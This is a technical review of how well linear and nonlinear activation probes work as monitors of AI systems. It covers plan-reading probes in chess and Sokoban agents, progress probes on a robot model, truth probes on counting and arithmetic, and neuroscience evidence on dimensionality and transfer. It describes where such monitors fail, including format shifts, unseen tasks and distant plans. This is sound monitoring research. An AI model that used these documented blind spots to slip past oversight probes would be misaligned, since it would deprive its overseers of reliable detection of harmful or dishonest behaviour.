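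The measure can also rise when the model is only copying. If a random string appears twice, the model has to store the first copy to predict the second, which raises the measure even though there is no rule to learn. Even a strong link between difficulty and this measure would not show that activations spread over more dimensions, because the model can represent new information along a few directions or many.

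## Planning: how far ahead a linear probe can read

A monitor that could read an agent's plan might catch a harmful action before the agent takes it. The number of steps ahead is also a simple measure of a plan's difficulty. If the directions that represent a plan change with the number of steps ahead, a probe that reads the next move well could fail on the tenth. Games are convenient for testing this because researchers can compare the plan a probe decodes with the moves that follow. But the game-playing networks in these experiments are much smaller than current language models, and they store information square by square.

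### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network proposes a move from the current position, without the search procedure that normally accompanies it. It is a transformer, like most language models, but it holds one vector for each of the 64 squares instead of one for each token. The study uses 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the third move is the player's second turn, after the opponent's reply.

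Their probe predicts the square where the third move will end. Let $h_y$ be the activation at square $y$ and $h_1$ the activation at the square where the first move ends. Leaving out a constant, the probe gives each square the score

$$s(y) = h_y^\top U^\top V h_1,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and picks the square with the highest score. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

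This probe reads $h_y$ along the direction $U^\top V h_1$, which depends on the first move and so changes from one position to the next. It is therefore not quite a linear probe, and a monitor with one fixed direction can't adjust to each position in this way.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the test to the seventh move, using probes it describes as linear. Accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was only slightly better than on a random network. The opponent's fourth move was harder to read than the player's fifth, so distance was not the only factor.

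Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by replacing the activation at one square with the activation from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the third move's square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares averaged 0.55. Cruz did the same at the seventh move's square and found a small effect.

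Both tests give weak results for the seventh move, so the network probably holds little information about it. But replacing one square at a time could miss information spread over several squares. That test also showed no clear effect for the opponent's moves, although probes could read them.

A readable plan doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally without deciding the move. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. When that happens, a probe could read the right plan and still predict the wrong move.

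The network can also represent more than one plan. Cruz selected about 600 puzzles in which it rated two first moves similarly. Disrupting its representation of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. A probe trained to predict only the best line would miss the alternative.

### Plans on a Sokoban board

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error and has no built-in search procedure. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of an 8 × 8 board.

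Linear probes were trained to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is one of the four directions or "never". A probe that reads one square has only 160 parameters. Similar probes were trained on the raw board for comparison.

The table shows the published F1 scores for the third layer, averaged over the five answers. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

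| What the probe predicts | What it reads | F1, agent's activations | F1, raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's movements | One square | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's movements | 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box movements | One square | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box movements | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The raw-board probes improve much more than the other probes when they can also read the neighbouring squares, which suggests that the agent stores most of its plan for a square at that square.

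These scores combine moves in the near and distant future. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, separated the two in another network with the same design. Individual coordinates of that network's activations, which they call channels, represent planned moves directly, so they didn't need a probe. Some channels predict moves well up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predict moves well from 10 steps ahead to the end of the game.

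The network uses the long-term channels when two boxes must cross the same square at different times and in different directions. It stores the second push in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then transfers it to a short-term one. The activation direction that represents a push therefore changes as the push gets closer. A probe trained only on the next 10 steps would probably learn the short-term channels and miss the distant part of the plan, even though that part is also linearly readable. Training the probe on moves at all distances should fix this.

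Apart from this change, longer plans don't seem to need new directions at each square. Each single-square probe has five possible answers, which differ along at most four directions, so the two probes together depend on at most eight, regardless of the plan's length. But a longer plan involves more squares, so the effective dimension of the whole board's activations (2,048 numbers per layer) could grow without making the single-square probes less accurate. This is a prediction based on how the agent stores its plans, since these experiments measured accuracy and not dimension.

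The Sokoban results don't show that long plans in a language model would be equally easy to read, because a language model has no board to spread a plan across. If it has to hold several future steps in one token's activation, each step may need its own directions, and the steps could interfere with one another.

Changing the decoded plan changed the agent's behavior. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. Doing this in the third layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% for random directions. When the two routes were for a box instead, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

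A probe's direction is not always the best one for changing behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next action, and succeeded 86.3% of the time by editing the box channels and 82.5% with a box probe. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and using the probe only 20.7%. Both movement figures are low partly because the movement channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

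### A missing plan and a plan in another form

When a probe fails to read a distant step, the network may not have planned that far, or it may store the plan in a form the probe can't read. Bush and colleagues found an example of each in their Sokoban agent.

For the first, the researchers built levels with a box and a target at the end of a corridor, and a second target at the entrance with another box beside it. Pushing the second box straight onto its target blocks the corridor, even though it looks like progress, so the agent has to plan back from the far end. The researchers let the agent wait for up to five steps before moving, while its network kept computing. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To solve at least half, it needed two waiting steps at length 10 and three at length 14.

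In examples with the longest corridor, the plan decoded by the probes during the wait at first included the blocking push. The planned path then grew backward from the end of the corridor, and once it reached the entrance, the agent changed its plan to move the box out of the way. The first reading correctly described a bad plan, and a more powerful probe would not have found the better one because the agent hadn't made it yet.

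Taufeeque and colleagues encountered a similar limit on a much larger board. Their network, trained on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend its planned paths. This helped the network maintain longer paths.

The second kind of failure appeared when Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action a fixed number of steps ahead, up to 10. These probes read a whole layer and had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent's activations contain much of this information, but they store it by square instead of by time step. Each square has its own planned move, so to find the third action, one has to start at the agent's square and follow the moves from square to square. A linear probe can't do this because its weights for each square are fixed,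 regardless of where the earlier moves lead.

The arrows map future box movements, but they don't show the order in which the agent will move the boxes or its path between them, as *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes. Separate probes for the next box and for the agent's direction were highly accurate, so simple probes may be able to read most of the missing information.

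The same problem could affect a monitor for a software agent. A probe trained to predict whether the agent will do something harmful in exactly five steps might fail, while one trained to predict what the agent will do to a particular file might succeed. If both fail, developers could give the agent more time to compute before it acts. If the probes then did better, that would suggest the plan had been incomplete, as in the corridor levels, but if they didn't, both explanations would remain possible.

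### Reading a robot's progress

Some robot monitors read only how much of a task remains. Unlike a plan, this single quantity doesn't reveal any future action, but researchers can compare it across tasks. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor on π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) built on PaliGemma, a model for images and text. π0.5 takes camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction, and outputs movements.

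Their linear probe estimates the share of the task's time that remains, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. It learns only from successful demonstrations, so it needs no examples of failure. If $\hat\zeta_t$ is the estimate at time $t$ and $\mu$ is the average length of the demonstrations, the monitor's score is

$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right).$$

The score rises when the robot falls behind schedule. For example, if half the usual time has passed but the probe estimates that 80% of the task remains, the score is 0.3.

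They tested the monitor on a real robot arm with six tasks and 20 attempts per task, half of them failures. To measure transfer, they trained the probe on three tasks and tested it on the other three, for all 20 ways of splitting the tasks. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing moments after a failure from normal ones.

| Task | Trained on all six tasks | Task not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
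| Stack one block on another | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Put a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Pick up one of two stacked spoons | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Move an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.84 |

The average on unseen tasks was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the best of the other monitors. On pouring coffee beans, the probe did worse than guessing when its training included the task but well when it didn't, which is hard to explain. The paper also gives an average of 0.78 for the first column, although its six values average 0.72. Each task had only ten failures, so the individual figures are uncertain. The simulated tests used 100 attempts per task and give stronger evidence of transfer, with an AUROC of 0.79 on both seen and unseen tasks.

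Part of this performance may come from the term $t/\mu$, which raises the score over time regardless of the activations, because moments after a failure come late in an attempt. A monitor that only measured elapsed time would probably beat guessing, but Bhardwaj and colleagues do not compare against one. The activations do make some difference, since a probe on π0.5 reached an AUROC of 0.93 and one on PaliGemma reached 0.88 in simulation with the same time term.

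The monitor is also better at detecting failures than at predicting them. At a threshold that flagged 5% of successful simulated attempts, it flagged 19% of failed ones by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

### What the progress probe depends on

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by much of the same team, compared a linear probe with small neural networks of up to 1,024 hidden units. Even the larger probes did much better with the real progress labels than with shuffled ones, so they weren't succeeding just by memorising labels. But a larger probe was hardly necessary, because a linear probe at the first layer of the model's language part already explained 95% of the variance in remaining time (R² = 0.95).

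That probe's estimates barely changed when the researchers switched the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same. This matched the robot's behaviour, because in a separate test the robot still reached for the original object in all ten attempts after such a change. But a monitor built on the probe could report steady progress while the robot carried out the wrong task.

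After retraining with swapped instructions, a linear probe at layer 10 responded to the change, but its R² on normal instructions was only 0.33. The low R² was partly due to the training labels, which marked the robot's progress as zero whenever the instruction was swapped. The researchers had no measurements of its actual progress on the new task.

How well the direction transferred to new tasks depended heavily on the choice of training tasks. With one training task, the average R² on the remaining tasks was about 0.05, and the best single task gave 0.39. With three training tasks, the average rose to about 0.37, then levelled off as more were added. The best combination of eight reached about 0.85, but some combinations did worse than always guessing the mean.

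Unlike the Sokoban plans, the progress reading did not give the researchers control over behaviour. They shifted the first layer's activations along the probe's direction to simulate a 20% jump in progress. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like its actions later in the task. The researchers tried only one direction, one layer and one size of shift, so a different edit might work.

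## Monkey prefrontal cortex: why more dimensions can help a linear classifier

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) reports recordings from the monkey prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and short-term memory. Its activity had more dimensions when the monkeys remembered correctly than when they made mistakes. This counts against the assumption, used to argue against activation monitors, that extra dimensions make a property harder for a linear classifier to read.

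The monkeys saw two objects, one after the other, drawn from a set of four, and had to remember both the objects and their order. They then had to recognise the sequence in some blocks of trials and reproduce it in others. With 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions. The researchers analysed 237 neurons, so the activity in each condition is a vector of 237 numbers, much like an activation in a language model.

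The researchers estimated how many ways of labelling the 24 conditions "yes" or "no" a linear classifier could reproduce from the neurons' activity, despite noise. They took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimension. There are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible labellings, so the highest possible dimension is 24.

On trials the monkeys got wrong, this dimension collapsed, yet a classifier could still identify the objects about as well as on correct trials. The neurons responded more weakly to combinations, such as one particular object in second place during a recall test. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a similar result in mice, which had to combine two cues to choose a direction. In one brain area, each neuron carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials. Both results are correlations, so they don't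 prove that the lost dimensions caused the mistakes.

### Counting what a flat boundary can separate

A theorem usually named after Thomas Cover explains why dimension and the number of possible classifications go together. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits earlier mathematicians with versions of the proof. For $p$ points and a flat boundary with $n$ adjustable weights, the number of labellings the boundary can separate is

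$$C(p, n) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

A line in a plane has three weights, two for its direction and one for its offset. A flat boundary in $D$ dimensions has $D+1$ weights. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line.

The proof adds one point at a time, as Orhan (2014) shows in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Suppose a boundary already separates the old points. If it can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one weight, so

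$$C(p+1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n-1).$$

Three points in a plane have eight possible two-class labellings, and a line can separate the classes in all of them. When a fourth point is added, six of the eight labellings have a separating line that can pass through it, so the new point can take either label. Those six give twelve labellings and the other two give one each, so a line can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points.

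If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings put diagonally opposite corners in the same class, as in the earlier example of honest and dishonest responses. This pattern is called XOR ("exclusive or"). If the points are in three dimensions and don't all lie in one plane, the formula gives $2(1+3+3+1) = 16$, so a flat boundary can separate the two classes in every labelling.

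The theorem also shows that a linear classifier could separate more labellings because the monkeys' neurons responded to combinations. If each neuron had only added separate responses to the kind of test, the first object and the second object, the 24 conditions would have had at most eight independent components, including a constant. A linear classifier could then have separated at most $C(24, 8) = 781{,}312$ labellings, less than 5% of the total.

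### Extra dimensions need extra examples

A boundary that can fit any labels tells us little about the next example. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training labels put it in one class and others put it in the other. If every separable labelling is equally likely, the probability of this in $D$ dimensions is

$$\frac{C(p, D)}{C(p, D+1)}.$$

For four training points in a plane, the probability that a new point is left undecided is 8/14, or 57%. Adding the third dimension, which makes XOR separable, raises it to 14/16, or 88%.

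A linear classifier trained on 450 examples, as many as Tsatsos used, could perfectly separate even random labels in the 4,096 dimensions of a mid-sized language model. Every new point in general position would be ambiguous, meaning that classifiers that separate the training examples perfectly could label it either way. With ten examples per dimension, or about 41,000, a new point would still have about an 11% probability of being ambiguous.

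Real probes do much better than this because real labels aren't random. Members of a class tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between classes. Both tendencies help a probe, but Cover's calculation leaves them out. Mathematicians have found it hard to extend the count to structured data (Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi, 2020, *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data*). The formula therefore shows why a probe shouldn't be judged by its fit to the training set, but it doesn't estimate how often a deployed probe will fail.

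### Readable everywhere, but not in the same direction

Developers train a monitor on some tasks and use it on others, so its boundary must separate the classes in the training tasks and also transfer to new ones. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) measured separability and transfer in the same neurons.

Two monkeys learned to hold or release a button in response to each of four images, and some correct responses earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses switched without warning between two sets of rules, or contexts, so the monkeys had to keep track of which one applied. Four images in two contexts make eight trial types, which can be split into two equal groups in 35 ways.

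The researchers measured separability by training a linear classifier on trials of all eight types and testing it on other trials of the same types. Its average accuracy over the 35 splits is their measure of dimension, which they call shattering dimensionality. They measured transfer by training a classifier on some types, such as rewarded trials, and testing it on the rest. They call this cross-condition generalization performance.

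The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in three brain areas. The table compares the periods just before and just after an image appeared. For the period before, the trial type is that of the previous trial.

| Brain area | Average accuracy over 35 splits, before | Average accuracy over 35 splits, after | Does context transfer before? | Does context transfer after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.70 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
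| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.75 | 0.89 | Yes | No |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.74 | 0.88 | Yes | Barely |

After the image appeared, a classifier trained on all trial types could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but classifiers trained on only some trial types did no better than chance on the others. Testing only the first classifier would not have revealed this failure to transfer. Higher dimension did not always harm transfer, however. Separability rose just as much in the hippocampus, where context still transferred, and classifiers for the expected reward and the planned action transferred in all three areas.

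Transfer of context was also 7 to 11 percentage points worse on trials the monkeys got wrong, while ordinary decoding showed no significant change. This contrast is not clear-cut, because ordinary decoding still fell by 5 to 7 points on average and those estimates were about three times as uncertain.

### One small example with both outcomes

In a variant of the square, the same extra dimension can be harmless or very harmful. The first coordinate is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, and the second is +1 on easy tasks and −1 on hard ones. The extra third coordinate is $\varepsilon$ times the product of the first two, so it represents the combination of honesty and difficulty.

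A probe trained on the two easy points projects activations onto $(1, 0, \varepsilon)$, the direction from honest answers to lies on easy tasks. On hard tasks that direction is $(1, 0, -\varepsilon)$, so the probe separates honest answers from lies by only $(1-\varepsilon^2)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$ times as much as it did on easy tasks.

| $\varepsilon$ | Participation ratio | Separable labellings, out of 16 | Separation kept on hard tasks |
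|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 14 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 16 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 16 | 60% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 16 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 16 | −60% |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the added dimension makes all 16 labellings separable and barely reduces transfer, provided the noise is small enough for a classifier to detect that dimension. Bernardi and colleagues found a wide range of such compromises between separability and transfer in simulations. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the old probe gets every hard case backwards, although the participation ratio is the same as for the flat square. A new probe trained on the hard tasks would separate lies from honest answers perfectly in every row.

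### What training and learning do to transfer

An artificial network can also represent properties in a way that is easy to read but doesn't transfer. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. From its last hidden layer, linear classifiers could separate the digits under all 35 ways of splitting them into two equal groups, with an average accuracy of 0.96. Only the two splits the network had learned to report transferred better than chance. If language models behave similarly, a probe for a property the model never had to use in training may work well on the tasks the probe was trained on and poorly on others.

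Dimension can also fall as a task becomes familiar. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two monkeys learned an XOR rule from scratch. A blue cue followed by a square, or a green cue followed by a diamond, predicted a reward, and the other two pairings did not. At first, classifiers could read colour, shape and their combination. As the monkeys learned, colour and shape became harder to read while the combination stayed readable, and average accuracy over all splits fell. When the researchers introduced new stimuli, the neurons came to represent the old and new versions of the rule along a shared direction.

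This suggests that unfamiliarity matters as well as difficulty. A hard task the model has practised extensively could have a compact representation that lets a probe work on similar tasks too, while an easier but novel task might not. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* also links higher dimension to worse transfer. It reports that disturbing brain activity directly with high-frequency stimulation raised the dimension of cortical activity and lowered cross-condition generalization.

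### Simple tasks give simple-looking data

Low dimension in an experiment may be due to the task and not the brain or model. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, prove an upper limit on the participation ratio, $D$, of averaged neural activity:

$$D \le \min\{M, \mathrm{NTC}\}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of recorded neurons, and NTC (neural task complexity) is roughly the number of clearly different activity patterns the task can produce. With $P$ separate stimuli, the NTC is $P$. For a movement of duration $T$, it depends on $\tau$, the time neural activity takes to change appreciably, because the activity can change direction only about $T/\tau$ times.

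They applied this to two monkeys reaching in eight directions. Direction adds a second factor, which depends on the angle $\Delta$ over which activity changes appreciably:

$$\mathrm{NTC} = \frac{4T}{\tau\Delta}.$$

In one monkey, the reach lasted 600 milliseconds, $\tau$ was 126 milliseconds and $\Delta$ was 1.82 radians, so the limit was 10.5 dimensions. The dimension measured from 109 neurons was 7.1. In the other monkey, the limit was 8.6 and the dimension measured from 42 neurons was 4.6. Discarding up to two thirds of the first monkey's neurons barely changed the measured dimension, but analysing shorter stretches of movement lowered it. Gao and Ganguli (2015) write in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* that richer data require more complex tasks, not just more neurons.

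The same caution applies to probes built on simple test sentences. If the sentences differ in only a few ways, their activations may look low-dimensional even if the model's representations are complex elsewhere. Lee and colleagues' templates fit this pattern, since dimension rose with the number of words that could vary independently. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, so a harder task can have more dimensions but doesn't have to. The bound is also loose for a written response, because a model's activation can change sharply from one token to the next.

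### A prediction for monitors

If harder tasks make models represent more combinations of properties, as the prefrontal cortex seems to, then probes trained on hard tasks should work better on those tasks than probes trained on easy ones. Researchers have tested this by training truth probes on single facts and testing them on counting and arithmetic, and by training probes on easy questions and testing them on hard ones.

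Training a probe on the tasks where it will be used doesn't guarantee that it will work, because a probe in more dimensions may need more labelled examples. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that, under a cryptographic assumption, no probe can learn a sufficiently complex rule from a feasible number of examples.

Developers could instead train one probe on many kinds of task. In the example with lies and honest answers, a probe trained on both easy and hard tasks can read the first coordinate alone, which works for every $\varepsilon$. This is harder if the tasks share no such coordinate. Suppose lying has a separate, perpendicular direction in each of $k$ kinds of task. A probe that reads the average of those directions keeps $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the separation in each, or 71% for two kinds of task but only 10% for a hundred. Even 10% might be enough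 if there is little noise, but with more noise the developer would need several probes, or one that reads several directions at once.

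## Truth probes: from single facts to counting and arithmetic

Researchers usually train truth probes on simple facts, because these are easy to label. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how well such probes work on statements that take more steps to check. They built six factual and three arithmetic tasks and graded them by the number of steps. The factual tasks all depend on knowing which country a city is in, so the harder ones don't require more obscure knowledge. The table gives a true statement from each task, some shortened.

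| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Single fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts joined | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Counting twice, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
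| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Half the statements in each task are false, and the false equations are off by at most 10. The researchers ran the statements through the chat versions of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict from the final token's activation whether the statement was true. This doesn't test lie detection, which would require a model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one, for example because researchers trained it to.

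### Where transfer stops

The table shows AUROC at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A probe "trained in place" learned from other statements of the same task, while one "carried over" learned from an easier task.

| Task | Trained in place | Carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Negated facts, two facts joined | Close to 1.0 | High, from single facts |
| Counting, five cities | 0.82 | 0.57, from two cities |
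| Three-operation arithmetic | 0.59, if the prompt asks whether the equation is correct | Below 0.65, from two operations |

Probes trained on single facts also did poorly on counting over five or six cities. Counting over two cities is a special case, because a model can check it by looking up two facts. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list, the AUROC of probes trained in place fell from about 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, then barely changed up to five. This suggests that the need to count matters more than the length of the statement. But statements also get longer as the tasks get harder, and the researchers don't rule out that length has an effect.

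Transfer sometimes worked in reverse, from arithmetic to facts. A probe trained on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on the three factual tasks without counting, so arithmetic and facts seem to share at least part of a direction for truth. The difficulty boundary appeared in all four models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had earlier tested probes trained on single statements on pairs joined by "and" or "or", but it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer.

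### Later layers and different prompts

The truth of simple facts became linearly readable in the early to middle layers, while the truth of equations and of counts over longer lists became readable in much later layers. A monitor at the layer where the truth of simple facts first becomes readable would therefore read harder statements before the model had finished computing whether they were true.

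Probes on early layers can fail even on simple facts. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on other single facts. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, which means it ranked nearly all false negations above true ones. A probe that detects only whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, where a direction that separates true from false the same way with or without negation came to explain more of the truth-related variation than one that reverses under negation.

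The truth directions also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the new directions for factual tasks without counting were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Probes trained without the instruction lost accuracy on single and negated facts at some layers and did consistently worse on counting, but arithmetic probes were less affected.

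The instruction also improved some transfer, but not to the harder tasks. With it, a probe trained on two-operation equations scored 0.96 on the factual tasks without counting, where it had been weak before. The word "Answer:" seems to contribute substantially to the change in probe directions, because without it the directions stayed close to those with no instruction. Random words before the statement, followed by "Answer:", also turned the directions, but less. Developers should therefore train a monitor on prompts in the format it will be used on.

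### Why each probe failed

At early layers, the old probe scored false negations above true ones because the model represents the truth of negated facts along a different direction. Probes trained on negated facts at those same layers could tell true negations from false ones.

The retrained probe scores 0.82 on five-city counting, so some of the signal is linear but lies along a direction the two-city probe did not learn. That probe may have learned to detect two matching facts rather than a correct count. The retrained probe still falls well short of its near-perfect score on two cities. The model may have miscounted, or it may hold the count in a form that a linear probe can't read. Poulis and colleagues did not measure how often the models count correctly or test nonlinear probes, so their results fit both explanations.

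Even the retrained probe scored only 0.59 on three-operation arithmetic with the instruction, so a different direction can't be the main problem there. The model may not have worked out the answer, since it had to do three operations without writing anything down. It can do such problems when it writes out its steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) dropped three-operator problems from one of its tests because the same model made too few mistakes on them.

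The training set may also have been too small for the probe to find a weak signal. It had 700 equations for 4,096 dimensions, and without the instruction the probe's direction accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in the activations, compared with 17% for single facts. However, the probe separated one-operation equations well when its direction accounted for only 1% of the variance, so a small share doesn't make a property unreadable.

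A nonlinear signal would also make sense, because an equation's truth depends on whether the stated answer matches the correct one. If the activation holds both numbers but not the result of comparing them, true and false equations form a pattern like XOR, which a linear probe can't separate. This explanation fits the argument in *The Validation Gap* (2025) that language models can compute arithmetic but fail to validate it.

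### Reading two numbers and comparing them

A monitor, rather than the model, can compare the answer the model is about to give with the correct one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and read the activation at the equals sign, just before the answer. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct first digit. The model got half of the sums wrong.

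A probe that reads the digit as a position along a single direction failed at both. Probes with a separate direction for each of the ten digits reached over 90% in the last layers. So did a probe with only two directions, which treats the digits as points around a circle and reads the angle:

$$\hat y = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x).$$

One direction is not enough because it can give very different digits the same reading, just as the tip of a clock's hand is at the same height at 2 and at 10.

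The monitor flags an error when the two predicted digits differ. Its accuracy was above 90% for most types of probe, including those that read each digit linearly. Comparing the digits makes the monitor nonlinear even when both its parts are linear.

Without further training, these monitors also reached about 85% on additions that the model wrote out while solving word problems, nearly matching monitors trained on those problems. The surrounding text was more complex, but each step was still a single addition.

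### Larger probes and control tasks

Another option is to replace the linear probe with a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries. But *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that a powerful enough probe may succeed by computing the answer itself, even if the activations don't represent it. For example, if an activation contains two numbers, the probe might learn to add them.

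Sun, Stolfo and Sachan checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, neural-network probes could recover the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes of the same kind couldn't accurately predict the first digit of the sum until much deeper layers. If the probes had been adding the numbers, they should have succeeded at layer 5 too.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a more general check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is

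$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose a neural-network probe scores 95% on the real task and 85% on the control, while a linear probe scores 92% and 60%. The neural-network probe is more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 10 points, compared with 32 for the linear probe. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from the neural-network probe's and interprets a negative result, here −22, as a sign that the neural-network probe is using spurious patterns.

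*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a simple lookup table can solve control tasks, so they may not resemble the real task. In a control task for truth probes, the random labels also have to belong to something that recurs across statements, such as a city or a number. If every statement gets its own random label, no probe, however powerful, can beat guessing on new statements.

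In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), such a control overturned a result on a task about the colours of objects. Neural-network probes included the right answer among their top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. With randomly reassigned labels, the same kind of probe reached 88% to 99%, so the first result was not evidence that the activations represent colour. Of 72 combinations of model and task, there were only five where neural networks found information that the simpler method had missed.

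For truth, recent comparisons also show little benefit from larger probes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), neural network probes had an average AUROC 0.037 higher than linear probes on medical questions, but the difference was within the margin of error in 15 of 16 comparisons. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), neural network probes were less accurate than linear ones. But these studies varied wording and context, not the number of steps needed to check a statement.

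Zhao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write out its reasoning on multi-step problems and compared methods for detecting incorrect steps. The table gives AUROC for two probes on the average activation of each step, and for a classifier that examines the computation behind the step.

| Problems | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Computation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
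| Arithmetic | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

For this classifier, Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network in each layer with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce that network's output. They then traced which dictionary entries influenced the model's prediction and how those entries were connected. The classifier used summary statistics of the resulting graph, such as the number of active entries and the strength of their influence. Its AUROC on arithmetic stayed fairly stable as the problems grew from 5 to 10 operators, but Zhao and colleagues think it requires too much computation for routine monitoring.

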